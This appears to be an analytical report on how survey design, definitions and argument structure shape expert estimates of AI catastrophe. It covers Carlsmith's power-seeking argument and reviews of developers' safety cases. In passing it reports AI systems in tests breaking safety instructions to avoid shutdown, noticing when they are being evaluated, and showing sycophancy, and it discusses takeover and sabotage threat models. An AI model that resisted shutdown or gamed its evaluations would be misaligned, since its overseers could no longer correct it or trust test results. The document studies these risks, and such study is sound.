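Public debate may encourage people to think in extremes. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, said that AI developers believed the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to New Vision's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026), the journalist Maria Ressa, who co-chairs a United Nations panel on AI, complained that people treat the risk either as killer robots or as something that "doesn't really matter". Panellists who think this way will find it hard to judge harms between these extremes.

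### AI as a tool or as an agent

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed experts to find the beliefs behind their disagreements about AI risk. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Of the 111 who responded, about two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field was most interested in a pattern among five of these statements.

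| Statement, slightly shortened | View of AI | Share agreeing | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | Tool | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | Tool | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | Tool | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
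| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | Agent | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | Agent | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

People who agreed with one of the tool statements tended to agree with the others, and they also wanted companies to build advanced AI sooner. Field concludes that experts hold one of two distinct worldviews, "AI as a controllable tool" or "AI as an uncontrollable agent".

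The data fit equally well with a looser pattern, in which people are spread evenly between two extremes. Field linked two statements wherever their correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant, and such a spread also produces links like these. Since 77% of respondents thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought people overstate those risks, at least about a fifth must have held both views. The five averages for safety researchers also need caution, because all are multiples of one-seventh and so probably come from just seven people.

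Field also asked how well respondents knew four concepts from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (In the abstract, Field writes that only 21% "had heard of" it, which doesn't match these results.) The most familiar concept was the alignment problem, or how to make AI systems reliably pursue human values, which 47% knew well or fairly well. For scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, the figure was 23%.

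Despite these gaps, respondents may have considered the ideas. Half of them expected self-preservation drives to emerge, although most didn't know the technical term for the argument. About 40% were also unfamiliar with two standard concepts from machine learning, their own field.

Respondents who knew the safety concepts were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of those unfamiliar with it. Among those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41% of those unfamiliar with it. Respondents more familiar with instrumental convergence also tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), with one rating accounting for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

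### Why the correlation doesn't show that the frame causes the worry

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. Worry could just as well lead people to the research. Someone who fears that an AI will resist being switched off will look for papers on the subject and learn the term "instrumental convergence". Profession may also explain both the worry and the knowledge. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme on AI safety, which attracts people who are already concerned and then teaches them the vocabulary.

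The tool view and low concern are linked partly by definition, because Field counts the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated as part of that view. But the main difficulty is that these statements measure beliefs, whereas a frame is a way of describing something. An engineer who predicts that future AI will have no goals has a reason to expect less danger. Testing whether the frame affects such estimates would require a split-sample test that calls the same system a tool in one version and an agent in the other.

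Field ran one randomised test, but it compared different texts rather than two descriptions of the same system. Each respondent read one of four passages and then rated the nine statements again. The passages were a warning by Stuart Russell, an older essay about dangerous technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future of AI, and a news article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but the change wasn't statistically significant, and responses after Aschenbrenner's account were similar to those after the news article.

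This is some evidence against a large effect of vividness on experts, and Field takes it as a sign that their worldviews are robust. But only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per passage. With groups that small, comparing final ratings could reliably detect only differences of about one point or more on the five-point scale. Vividness may also put some experts off. One respondent, when asked what was wrong with the reading, complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

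### A new kind of agent or a normal technology?

There are serious arguments for both starting points. The argument for treating advanced AI as a new kind of agent begins with instrumental convergence. A system can't achieve most goals if it is switched off first, so one that plans well enough has a reason to prevent this, even if nobody designed it to preserve itself. Older technologies such as dams can fail, but they don't search for ways around the engineers who maintain them. If an AI system could do that, the safety record of earlier technologies would be a poor guide to its risks, and safeguards that work against accidents might fail.

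The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by the 40-member panel that Ressa co-chairs, contains evidence for this view. AI agents can plan and use tools to reach a goal with little supervision, and in one study the length of the software tasks they could complete doubled every four to seven months. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading systems are also getting better at recognising when somebody is testing them, which makes reassuring test results harder to trust. Researchers often design such tests to provoke bad behaviour, so it may be rarer in ordinary use, but the tests still show that the systems are capable of it.

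The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend the opposite starting point in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that people can keep control of AI and that its effects will arrive gradually. They still consider it important, and compare it to electricity and the internet. Their argument depends on the difference between what AI can do and what organisations let it do. A system that passes the bar exam can't yet replace a lawyer, and a hospital or power company has to test a new system, retrain its staff and satisfy regulators before relying on it. This usually takes years, and mistakes made during that time show people what to fix.

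Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a dangerous system would get the power it needs to cause a catastrophe. If an AI has misread simpler instructions in less important work, a company is unlikely to put it in charge of something important. They would rather rely on ordinary safety engineering, such as limited permissions, monitoring and backup systems, than on making the AI's goals perfect. These measures can work even if nobody knows the system's actual goals.

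The United Nations panel's report supports Narayanan and Kapoor on several points. It says access to AI "does not by itself generate economic value", because organisations first have to change how they work. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and it prevented blindness where a care network already existed to treat them. But other evidence in the report suggests the delay may be shorter than for earlier technologies. The web took about 15 years to reach a billion users, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million in two months, and more than a billion people now use conversational AI every week. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that trying a chatbot is very different from letting it run a power grid.

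Panellists who think of AI as a new kind of agent and those who think of it as normal technology can both see the same incident as support for their view. If an agent bypasses a control in a test, the first group may see an early warning of what more capable systems will do, while the second may see a fault that testing caught in time. To resolve this, both groups would have to state beforehand what they expect, such as how often such bypasses will recur after developers try to fix them.

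### What two panels meant by a catastrophe

The imagined harm can vary even more than the picture of AI. Saeri and colleagues' MIT Delphi study and LEAP's ninth survey both asked experts about catastrophes caused by AI, but LEAP also asked about a smaller "major harm event".

| | Saeri and colleagues | LEAP, catastrophe | LEAP, major harm event |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has to happen | More than 1 million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm in one of eight other areas | More than 10% of people die within five years | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage |
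| What experts judged | Each of 24 risks separately | AI as a whole | AI as a whole |
| Period | Late 2025 to late 2030 | By 2030, 2050 and 2100 | By 2050 |
| Conditions | Business as usual or pragmatic mitigation | Slow or rapid AI progress | None stated |
| Summary figure | Mean | Median | Median |

A tenth of the world's population is more than 800 million people, so LEAP's definition of a catastrophe requires over 800 times as many deaths as the Delphi study's. The studies also set different conditions, as one varied efforts to reduce the risks and the other varied the capabilities of AI.

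Under business as usual, the experts in the Delphi study gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Their highest estimates were 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18.0% for the concentration of power. Even with pragmatic mitigation, they put every risk above 5%.

LEAP's experts, asked about a much larger catastrophe, gave far lower estimates. Their median was 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progresses slowly, and 1%, 5% and 10% if it progresses rapidly. The Forecasting Research Institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, with no stated condition on AI progress.

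The panels' estimates do not show that one considers a catastrophe seventy times more likely than the other does. LEAP's smaller event allows a better comparison, because it has the same financial threshold as the Delphi study. The median expert gave it a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and, if it does happen, a 50% chance of happening by 2035. They also gave a 25% chance by 2031, which probably depends on the same condition. If so, the overall chance by 2031 is about 16% (25% of 62%).

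Judging by deaths and money alone, this event should be more likely than any of the catastrophes in the Delphi study. It requires only 50 deaths, and any use of AI can cause it. But 16% is lower than the Delphi panel's estimate for dangerous capabilities alone. So the definitions of deaths and financial losses can't explain the whole gap.

Several other differences could explain the rest. The Delphi study also counted harms such as "authoritarian lock-in" and a global loss of privacy, which need not kill anyone or cause a measurable loss. It reported means, which a few high answers can raise. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 91%, the mean is 10% but the median is still 1%. The Delphi panel was also recruited from specialists in AI risk, who rated only risks within their own expertise. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be unusually worried about those risks.

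The response format may also have mattered. Experts in the Delphi study divided 100 points among five levels of harm, so an expert who had no idea and spread the points evenly would give a catastrophe a 20% probability. LEAP's experts estimated the probability of the event directly, without having to compare it with four milder outcomes.

The estimates for the 18 risks don't imply that disaster is nearly certain either. If each risk had exactly a 10% chance and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. But Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability, and they warn that the risks are probably linked. A single cyberattack, for example, could count under several of them.

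LEAP's experts also disagreed about which catastrophes to attribute to AI. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk of a global catastrophe this century to AI. In their written reasons, experts who gave a high share argued that AI will play some part in almost any disaster, while others treated disasters without AI as substantial risks. If somebody uses an AI system to help design a virus that kills a billion people, one expert may call it an AI catastrophe and another a pandemic. Their estimates for AI would then differ even if they agreed on what would happen.

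### Which harms were easy to imagine?

Saeri and colleagues give reasons to doubt their own scale. They think experts may find a severe security incident easier to imagine than gradual economic or social change, which could have raised the estimates for weapons and cyberattacks relative to those for unemployment. They also suspect that some experts focused on financial loss because it is easy to quantify.

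A loss could count as a "catastrophe" in the Delphi study and still be much less dramatic than the word suggests. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. If AI progresses rapidly, LEAP's median expert expects $70 billion in 2031 and sees a one-in-four chance of at least $93 billion, which is close to the study's threshold for a catastrophe. The threshold was originally $10 billion, but Saeri and colleagues raised it after a pilot test because some existing losses were already larger. The change left a gap in the scale, so a loss of $50 billion is too large for "severe", which ends at $10 billion, and too small for "catastrophic".

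The areas of harm don't match well either. Saeri and colleagues suggest that permanent authoritarian rule may be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million, yet both thresholds fall under the same level. One expert thinking about dictatorship and another about fraud could therefore give the same answer while picturing disasters of very different sizes. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a public summary of the study, lists "Many risks could have catastrophic outcomes" as its first finding, and many readers will probably take that to mean mass death.

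The categories roughly separate AI as a tool from AI as an agent. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to cause harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception and self-replication, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or an AI pursuing the wrong goals. The two estimates, 21.0% and 21.5%, are almost identical, but this doesn't show that the frame makes no difference, because the categories describe different events and partly different experts rated them. The categories also overlap, since an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon would fit both.

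None of the study's ten areas of harm covered harm to animals or suffering by AI systems themselves. Saeri and colleagues told experts to rate AI suffering by adapting the area on human rights. Several experts said their ratings reflected confusion about how to do this. The researchers left the results out of the main figures and caution against reading the low ratings as a judgement that the issue is unimportant.

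Salience may also have affected the experts' answers in this study. Each expert rated the risks they knew about and also chose, from the full list of 24, the three that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use came eighth in this vote but 20th in the severity ratings. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have chosen risks outside their expertise because those risks were salient, or that they cared about something the severity scale didn't capture. The first explanation fits the fact that overreliance is easy to observe in daily life. The second could also apply, because a person can reasonably be more concerned about a common moderate harm than about a rare severe one.

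### How the United Nations panel defined AI

An expert panel's definition of its subject can also influence other people's judgements. The United Nations panel describes AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act". It says they use their inputs to work out what to produce, with varying degrees of autonomy, and that modern ones "learn from experience represented by data".

In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that the United Nations panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who build it. He compares it with earlier definitions. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defined AI as systems that pursue "human-defined objectives" and "are designed to operate" with some autonomy. The OECD dropped both phrases in 2023. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 restored the reference to design but not to human-defined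 objectives, and the panel's definition mentions neither design nor objectives. Salvaggio calls the result a "system from nowhere", an AI that seems to act independently of any company.

Salvaggio thinks this affects how the panel explains harm. For example, the panel writes that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", a tendency to flatter users and agree with them. He would say that companies strengthened this tendency by training models on human ratings, and that executives then released the models. His version draws attention to decisions that a regulator could change, such as how a company rewards a model during training.

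Salvaggio is right about the definition, but he exaggerates when he says that the people responsible are "effectively absent from the report". Right after the definition, the panel explains that AI systems learn from "human cultural traces" such as texts and images. Later it writes that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and when to release a model, and largely design their own safety evaluations. Salvaggio himself quotes a passage in which the panel blames harm mainly on "design and deployment decisions".

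The panel also has a reason to describe AI as something that acts. Developers choose how to train a system, but they may not choose or foresee everything it does afterwards. If an agent ignores an instruction, engineers most need to know how it behaved and under what conditions, and saying only that a company built it leaves that out. Salvaggio argues that describing AI as something that acts encourages people to imagine intentions that aren't there. That warning is fair for words like "lying", but the behaviour can be dangerous without any intention behind it.

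This is emphasis framing, because both descriptions can be true of the same system. Salvaggio offers no evidence that the panel's definition changed anyone's estimate of risk or opinion about who is responsible, and nobody seems to have tested whether it did. The Delphi study suggests that experts readily hold people responsible when asked to. They rated the developers of general-purpose AI as highly or primarily responsible for nearly all of the 24 risks, including those in which the AI itself is the source of danger, although Saeri and colleagues had put developers on the list of possible answers.

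## Does splitting a risk argument into steps or scenarios change the verdict?

Splitting a risk into parts can change how likely it seems, even if the parts add up to the same event. People usually judge an event more probable when a question lists more of the ways it could happen, and they give too little weight to whatever the list leaves out. Dividing an argument for danger into a chain of steps may make the danger seem less probable, but there is much less evidence for this.

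### Causes missing from a list

Engineers often analyse accidents with a fault tree, a diagram that divides a failure into possible causes and then divides those causes further. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment they published in 1978 about a car that won't start. The full tree had six main branches, such as the battery and the ignition system, plus "all other problems". Some people saw a shorter tree with three of the branches missing. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch.

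People who noticed the gaps should have moved the share of the missing branches to "other". They moved only a small part of it.

| Who judged | Branches removed | "Other", full tree | "Other", shorter tree, if nothing were overlooked | "Other", shorter tree, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 8% | 47% | 14% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 8% | 61% | 23% |
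| Car mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6% | 44% | 22% |

The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience, and the researchers call them almost as insensitive to the missing branches as laypeople, which seems a little harsh. The mechanics moved about two-fifths of the missing branches' share to "other", while students who saw the same shorter tree moved about a sixth. But with only 13 mechanics in one group and 16 in the other, the difference could be due to chance.

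In a follow-up study, people who saw a shorter tree also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start. An omission can therefore lower the estimate of the whole risk as well as change how much of it people attribute to each cause. The researchers also found that people judged a branch more important when it was split in two.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible reasons why people neglect the "other" category. People may not think of the missing causes, they may be unsure which category a cause belongs to, or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. The last reason is a form of information leakage. Such trust would be sensible if the tree had been drawn carefully, but it would be risky in a safety case. If a developer lists theft of the model and misuse by customers but not sabotage by the model itself,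 adding a line for "other hazards" probably won't make reviewers give sabotage its proper weight.

### Support theory

Amos Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler offered a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of one event can therefore get different probabilities. Each description has some support, s, which is how strong the evidence for it seems. When a person compares description A with its alternative B, the judged probability of A is

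P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)].

Unpacking a description means naming the separate ways it could come true. If A describes the same event as "A₁ or A₂", the theory assumes that s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂), so naming the parts generally adds support and never reduces it.

Suppose a panellist gives "AI causes a catastrophe" 1 unit of support and "AI does not cause a catastrophe" 19 units. Her probability of catastrophe is 1/20, or 5%. The organiser then rewords the question to ask about a catastrophe "through misuse, an accident or loss of control". She now gives the three causes 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7 units, which add up to 1.8, so her estimate rises to 1.8/20.8, or about 9%, even though she has learned nothing new about AI. If the organiser had instead listed the ways in which things could go well, and this had raised her support for "AI does not cause a catastrophe" from 19 to 28.5 units, her estimate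 would have fallen to about 3%.

In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues tested the theory on doctors and medical students. They told 59 hospital doctors at Stanford about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others saw a list that also named appendicitis and two infections. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50%, while those with the long list gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69%. The estimate for gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

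Another 52 physicians, at Tel Aviv University, read about a 67-year-old man in hospital after a heart attack. Each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes. The average estimates were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years. Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so the probabilities should total 100%, but they came to 164%.

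A doctor might reasonably assume that nobody would ask about an outcome unless it was fairly likely. Redelmeier and colleagues accept that this may contribute to the excess, but they had told these physicians that others were judging different outcomes, so the physicians had little reason to infer that theirs was likely. They also asked 149 medical students about the same patient. Half estimated his chance of surviving his hospital stay (78% on average), and half estimated his chance of dying during it (21%). These averages add up to 99%, so people don't simply overestimate whatever they are asked about. The excess appears when the alternative contains several unnamed possibilities.

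Support theory therefore predicts no framing effect in the test suggested earlier, which compares estimates of the chance that AI causes extinction with estimates of the chance that it doesn't. Organisers would be more likely to find an effect if they asked one group about extinction through misuse, another about accidents and a third about loss of control, then compared the sum of their estimates with a single estimate for all causes.

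Unpacking can also change decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues described a patient with fever and a headache to 148 medical students and reminded them that many diagnoses were possible. A brain scan was recommended by 20% of students when the reminder mentioned only sinusitis, and by 32% when it also named four more serious conditions.

### The pull toward equal shares

The number of categories in a question can matter too. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people's probability estimates shift toward an equal share for each category. They think people start with equal shares and then adjust too little for what they know. The bias was smaller among people who knew the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis, a field that often relies on such estimates, also showed it. Fox and Clemen argue that the usual explanations for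 the fault-tree results, such as forgotten causes and unclear categories, can't fully account for this bias.

A simple model shows how much the number of categories could matter. Suppose a panellist's answer is λ/n + (1 − λ)b, where n is the number of categories, b is the probability she would give if the categories had no influence, and λ is the weight she gives to an equal split across categories. Let b be 2% and λ be 0.25. If she divides 100 points between "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", she gives catastrophe 14%. If she divides them among five levels of harm, as in the MIT Delphi study, she gives the top level 6.5%.

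An organiser who asked both questions could calculate λ and b from the answers. The answers differ by 7.5 points and the equal shares (50% and 20%) by 30, so λ is 7.5/30, or a quarter, and b must be 2%. Real answers would be noisier, and λ might differ between the questions, but comparing two sets of categories would at least show whether the answers depend on the categories used.

Looking for the correct set of categories is less promising, because there may not be one. *How Many Alternatives?* points out that in many practical predictions and diagnoses, people can dispute the list of possibilities or find it incomplete. A panel could reasonably divide AI catastrophes by who causes them or by what they destroy.

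### Chains of steps and separate routes

Arguments about AI risk often combine several probabilities into one. Suppose a disaster can happen only if six steps all occur, and a panellist gives each an 80% chance. The chance of disaster is 0.8⁶, or 26%. Now suppose that any of five independent routes would lead to disaster, and she gives each a 10% chance. The chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The total is higher for the routes, even though she rated each route as unlikely and each step as likely.

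An author can usually describe the same danger as a series of steps or as a set of scenarios, and the choice influences how readers assess it. If a disaster requires six failures, preventing any one of them would prevent the disaster, so each step is also an opportunity to avoid it. Presenting the steps leads readers to look for the least likely one, while presenting separate scenarios leads them to wonder whether anyone can prevent them all.

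Small errors in the individual estimates also compound. If the right probability for each of the six steps is 90%, the chance of disaster is 53%, about twice the panellist's answer. If the right probability for each of the five routes is 5%, the chance of disaster is 23%, little more than half of what she calculated.

She can multiply the steps only if she judges each one on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. For three steps, the rule is

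P(A₁ and A₂ and A₃) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × P(A₃ given A₁ and A₂).

Suppose two safeguards both have to fail, and both depend on the same problem, which is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, each fails with probability 90%, and if it is easy, 10%. Each safeguard then has a 50% chance of failing overall. If the first fails, the problem is probably hard, so the chance that the second fails too is 82%. The chance that both fail is therefore 50% of 82%, or 41%. Someone who ignores the connection will multiply 50% by 50% and get 25%.

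Engineers have made this mistake with real systems. Slovic and colleagues mention the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their electrical cables ran too close together. If each system had a 1% chance of failing, treating them as independent would put the chance of losing all five at one in ten billion.

The total risk from separate routes also depends on how the routes are connected. If five routes each have a 10% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is about 41% if they are independent, 10% if they always occur together, and 50% if no two can occur together.

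### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known chain of this kind is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimated the probability that by 2070 people lose control of AI systems that seek power for themselves, and that this destroys humanity's long-term potential. He considered systems that make plans, understand what they could gain by controlling people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy.

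Each probability in the table is conditional on the steps above it having happened. The superforecasters' figures are medians from May 2023, when Good Judgment, a forecasting company, finished reviewing the report.

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
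| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six, multiplied | 5% | 0.2% |

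Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for disasters that don't fit every premise. In May 2022 he raised his estimate from 5% to more than 10%, which wouldn't have required a large change to any one premise. Adding ten percentage points to the probability of each of the first five premises would raise the product from 5% to 12%, and subtracting ten from each would lower it to about 2%.

He describes his numbers as unstable. When he entered low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations stood out to him. Estimates varied far more among invited reviewers, who worked through the same premises and reached totals from far below 1% to more than 75%.

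Open Philanthropy paid Good Judgment $231,000 for the superforecasters' review, which also covered when AI would reach human level. The forecasters first worked alone, then challenged each other's views on a shared platform and revised their answers. The report they reviewed contained Carlsmith's own probabilities, so they may have anchored on these, although their final answers were often far from his.

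The separate steps show where the two sides disagree. The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three steps, whose probabilities multiply to 42% for them and 21% for him. They were much more optimistic about the fourth and fifth, which concern whether people would stop dangerous systems in time. If the two sides had exchanged only their final numbers, they might have spent their time arguing about whether such AI is possible.

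The last step, whether permanently losing power would be an existential catastrophe for humanity, differs from the others because it depends partly on what makes the future valuable. A good forecasting record is little help in judging that. Replacing the superforecasters' 40% for this step with Carlsmith's 95% would raise the product of their estimates from 0.2% to 0.5%.

### Do long chains make estimates too low?

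Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about AI for decades, calls the danger of such calculations the "multiple-stage fallacy". Carlsmith takes the objection seriously and lists three ways it could apply to his report.

People estimating a later step may fail to imagine having learned that the earlier steps were true. A forecaster who doubts that AI systems will ever do $1 trillion of damage may carry that doubt into the next step, where she is supposed to assume that they have, and so count it twice.

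People may also be reluctant to give any step a very high probability. If six steps should each get 98%, the correct product is 89%. A forecaster who never goes above 90% gets 53%, and the author could lower her estimate to 28% just by splitting each step in two.

Finally, the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore accepts that the product of his probabilities is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, though he says he would be much less worried if one of the premises turned out to be false.

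Nate Soares, who was running Yudkowsky's institute when he reviewed the report, similarly argued that it is more natural to think of disaster as having many routes than as requiring many steps. Another reviewer thought that the report concentrates on avoiding catastrophe when it should focus on how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Reaching that state also takes several steps. Developers have to solve the technical problem, competitors have to use the solution, and the arrangement has to last. A reader who doubts each step will end up pessimistic for the same reason that Carlsmith's readers may end up optimistic.

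Soares is right that a chain of steps hides other routes to disaster, but that doesn't show how probable those routes are. Someone who thinks there are many has to name them and judge how probable each one is, and support theory suggests that naming them will itself make disaster seem more likely.

Carlsmith's main reply is that a short argument can hide how many things have to go wrong. A panellist who reads a story about an AI takeover and answers 30% may never have asked why a company would deploy the system, or why nobody stopped it after the first accident. Carlsmith adds that a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better, and that some events do require many conditions.

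Asking directly for the probability of catastrophe, instead of using a chain of steps, may also bias estimates. If Fox and Clemen are right, a question with two possible answers may pull people toward 50%. For an event that a panellist considers very unlikely, a direct question could therefore produce an estimate that is too high, just as a chain could produce one that is too low.

Carlsmith also rewrote the argument with three premises (65%, 35% and 20%) and again got about 5%. In other versions, he listed ways humanity could avoid the catastrophe and estimated a probability of about 95% that at least one would happen. But he had already settled on his original numbers and was trying to keep the versions consistent, and he doubts that the exercise removed much bias. Testing whether the rewording makes a difference would require people who had not seen the six premises.

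The superforecasters' median for the whole argument was 1%, five times the 0.2% in the table. This looks like better evidence for the objection, but the gap could arise even if nobody had committed the fallacy, because 0.2% is the product of six medians and may not match any individual's view. Suppose one forecaster gives two steps 10% and 90%, another gives them 90% and 10%, and a third gives both 10%. The median for each step is 10%, so multiplying the medians gives 1%. But multiplying each forecaster's own answers gives 9%, 9% and 1%, with a median of 9%.

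Good Judgment also asked for the chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, assuming AGI exists by 2070. The median was 6%. The forecasters gave AGI by 2070 a 40% chance, so the two estimates together imply about a 2.4% chance of AGI by 2070 followed by such a catastrophe by 2200. That is higher than 1%, but it covers 130 more years and a different kind of system.

### A test of the two methods

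Good Judgment asked its forecasters whether the product of their six probabilities differed from the estimate they would have given directly. But a forecaster who has just calculated the product may adjust her direct estimate to match it, much as people repeat their first answer when they see a second version of the disease problem.

A split-sample test would avoid this. Organisers could give all panellists the same background material, with no one's probability estimates included, and divide them at random into four groups. The first group would estimate the chance of catastrophe directly, the second in three steps and the third in six. The fourth would estimate the chance of several routes to catastrophe, including "any other route", and how likely these are to occur together. The organisers would calculate each person's overall probability before taking each group's median. The groups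 would have to be large, because individual estimates of this risk vary so widely that even a threefold difference between small groups could be due to chance.

If the group with six steps gave lower totals than the group with three, the organisers could investigate why by adding a step that is almost certain, such as "at least one company is still developing AI in 2030". Giving that step 99% would lower a panellist's total by only 1%, so a much larger drop would suggest that she is reluctant to give high probabilities. To check whether people take the earlier steps seriously, the organisers could describe those steps to some panellists in a realistic news report and see whether their estimates for the next step rise.

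To find out which layout is more accurate, organisers would have to test the same methods on events that also depend on several steps but resolve within a year or two. For example, a regulator would fine an AI company over a security breach only after the breach, an investigation and a ruling. With a few hundred such questions, researchers could see whether events happen more often than the step-by-step estimates imply, or less often than the direct estimates imply. The result might not apply to human extinction, but it would be better evidence than either side has now.

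## Does it matter whether reviewers are asked to test a case for safety or a case for danger?

The framing probably matters, because reviewers who start from a developer's argument tend to examine the dangers the developer listed, while those who start from the system itself can add their own. The framing also determines which conclusion reviewers default to when the evidence is unclear. The main published reviews of AI developers' cases can't show how much this changes verdicts, because none compared the two approaches.

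### What the developer decides first

The developer who writes a safety case chooses the claim, the situations it covers and the evidence for it. Suppose a company claims that its coding agent can't steal customers' data, and supports this with 200 tests in which the agent tried and failed. A reviewer can ask whether the tests were hard enough, or whether the agent was really trying. She is less likely to ask what happens if the agent deletes the data by accident, because nothing in the document is about deletion.

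Companies are beginning to use such cases in their decisions. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that it reviews a model before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

Clymer and colleagues cite two critics of safety cases from older industries. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that safety arguments often leave out important considerations or threats, and that assessors may not notice. Charles Haddon-Cave raised a similar concern in his 2009 review of the 2006 crash of an RAF Nimrod, a British military aircraft with 14 people on board. He proposed turning safety cases into "risk cases" so that assessors would concentrate on what could fail.

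Much of the support for this criticism comes from accidents and from practitioners' experience. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) mentions an outside review that found a missile-defence system could launch a missile inadvertently. Someone involved attributed the finding partly to the reviewers having no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe. Such stories show that outsiders can find a hazard the developers missed, but not how often the developers would have found it themselves or how often outsiders find nothing.

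The fault-tree experiments are better evidence that people overlook gaps. In them, even experienced car mechanics made too little allowance for causes missing from the tree. But the mechanics were estimating how often each cause occurs, which isn't quite the same as searching a document for omissions.

### Who gets the benefit of the doubt?

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, while a risk case judged alone would put it on the critics. Suppose a regulator tolerates at most a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, and a reviewer thinks the evidence is compatible with anything from 0.02% to 1%. If the regulator asks whether the developer has shown that the risk is below 0.1%, she should say no. She should also say no if the regulator asks whether critics have shown that the risk is above 0.1%. The first answer would normally block the system, but the second would normally let it through.

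The reviewer has made no mistake, because the two questions are different. The task would have a framing effect only if it changed her estimate, for example if a month of looking for faults raised her range to between 0.1% and 5%. An organiser can check for this by asking every reviewer for a probability as well as a verdict.

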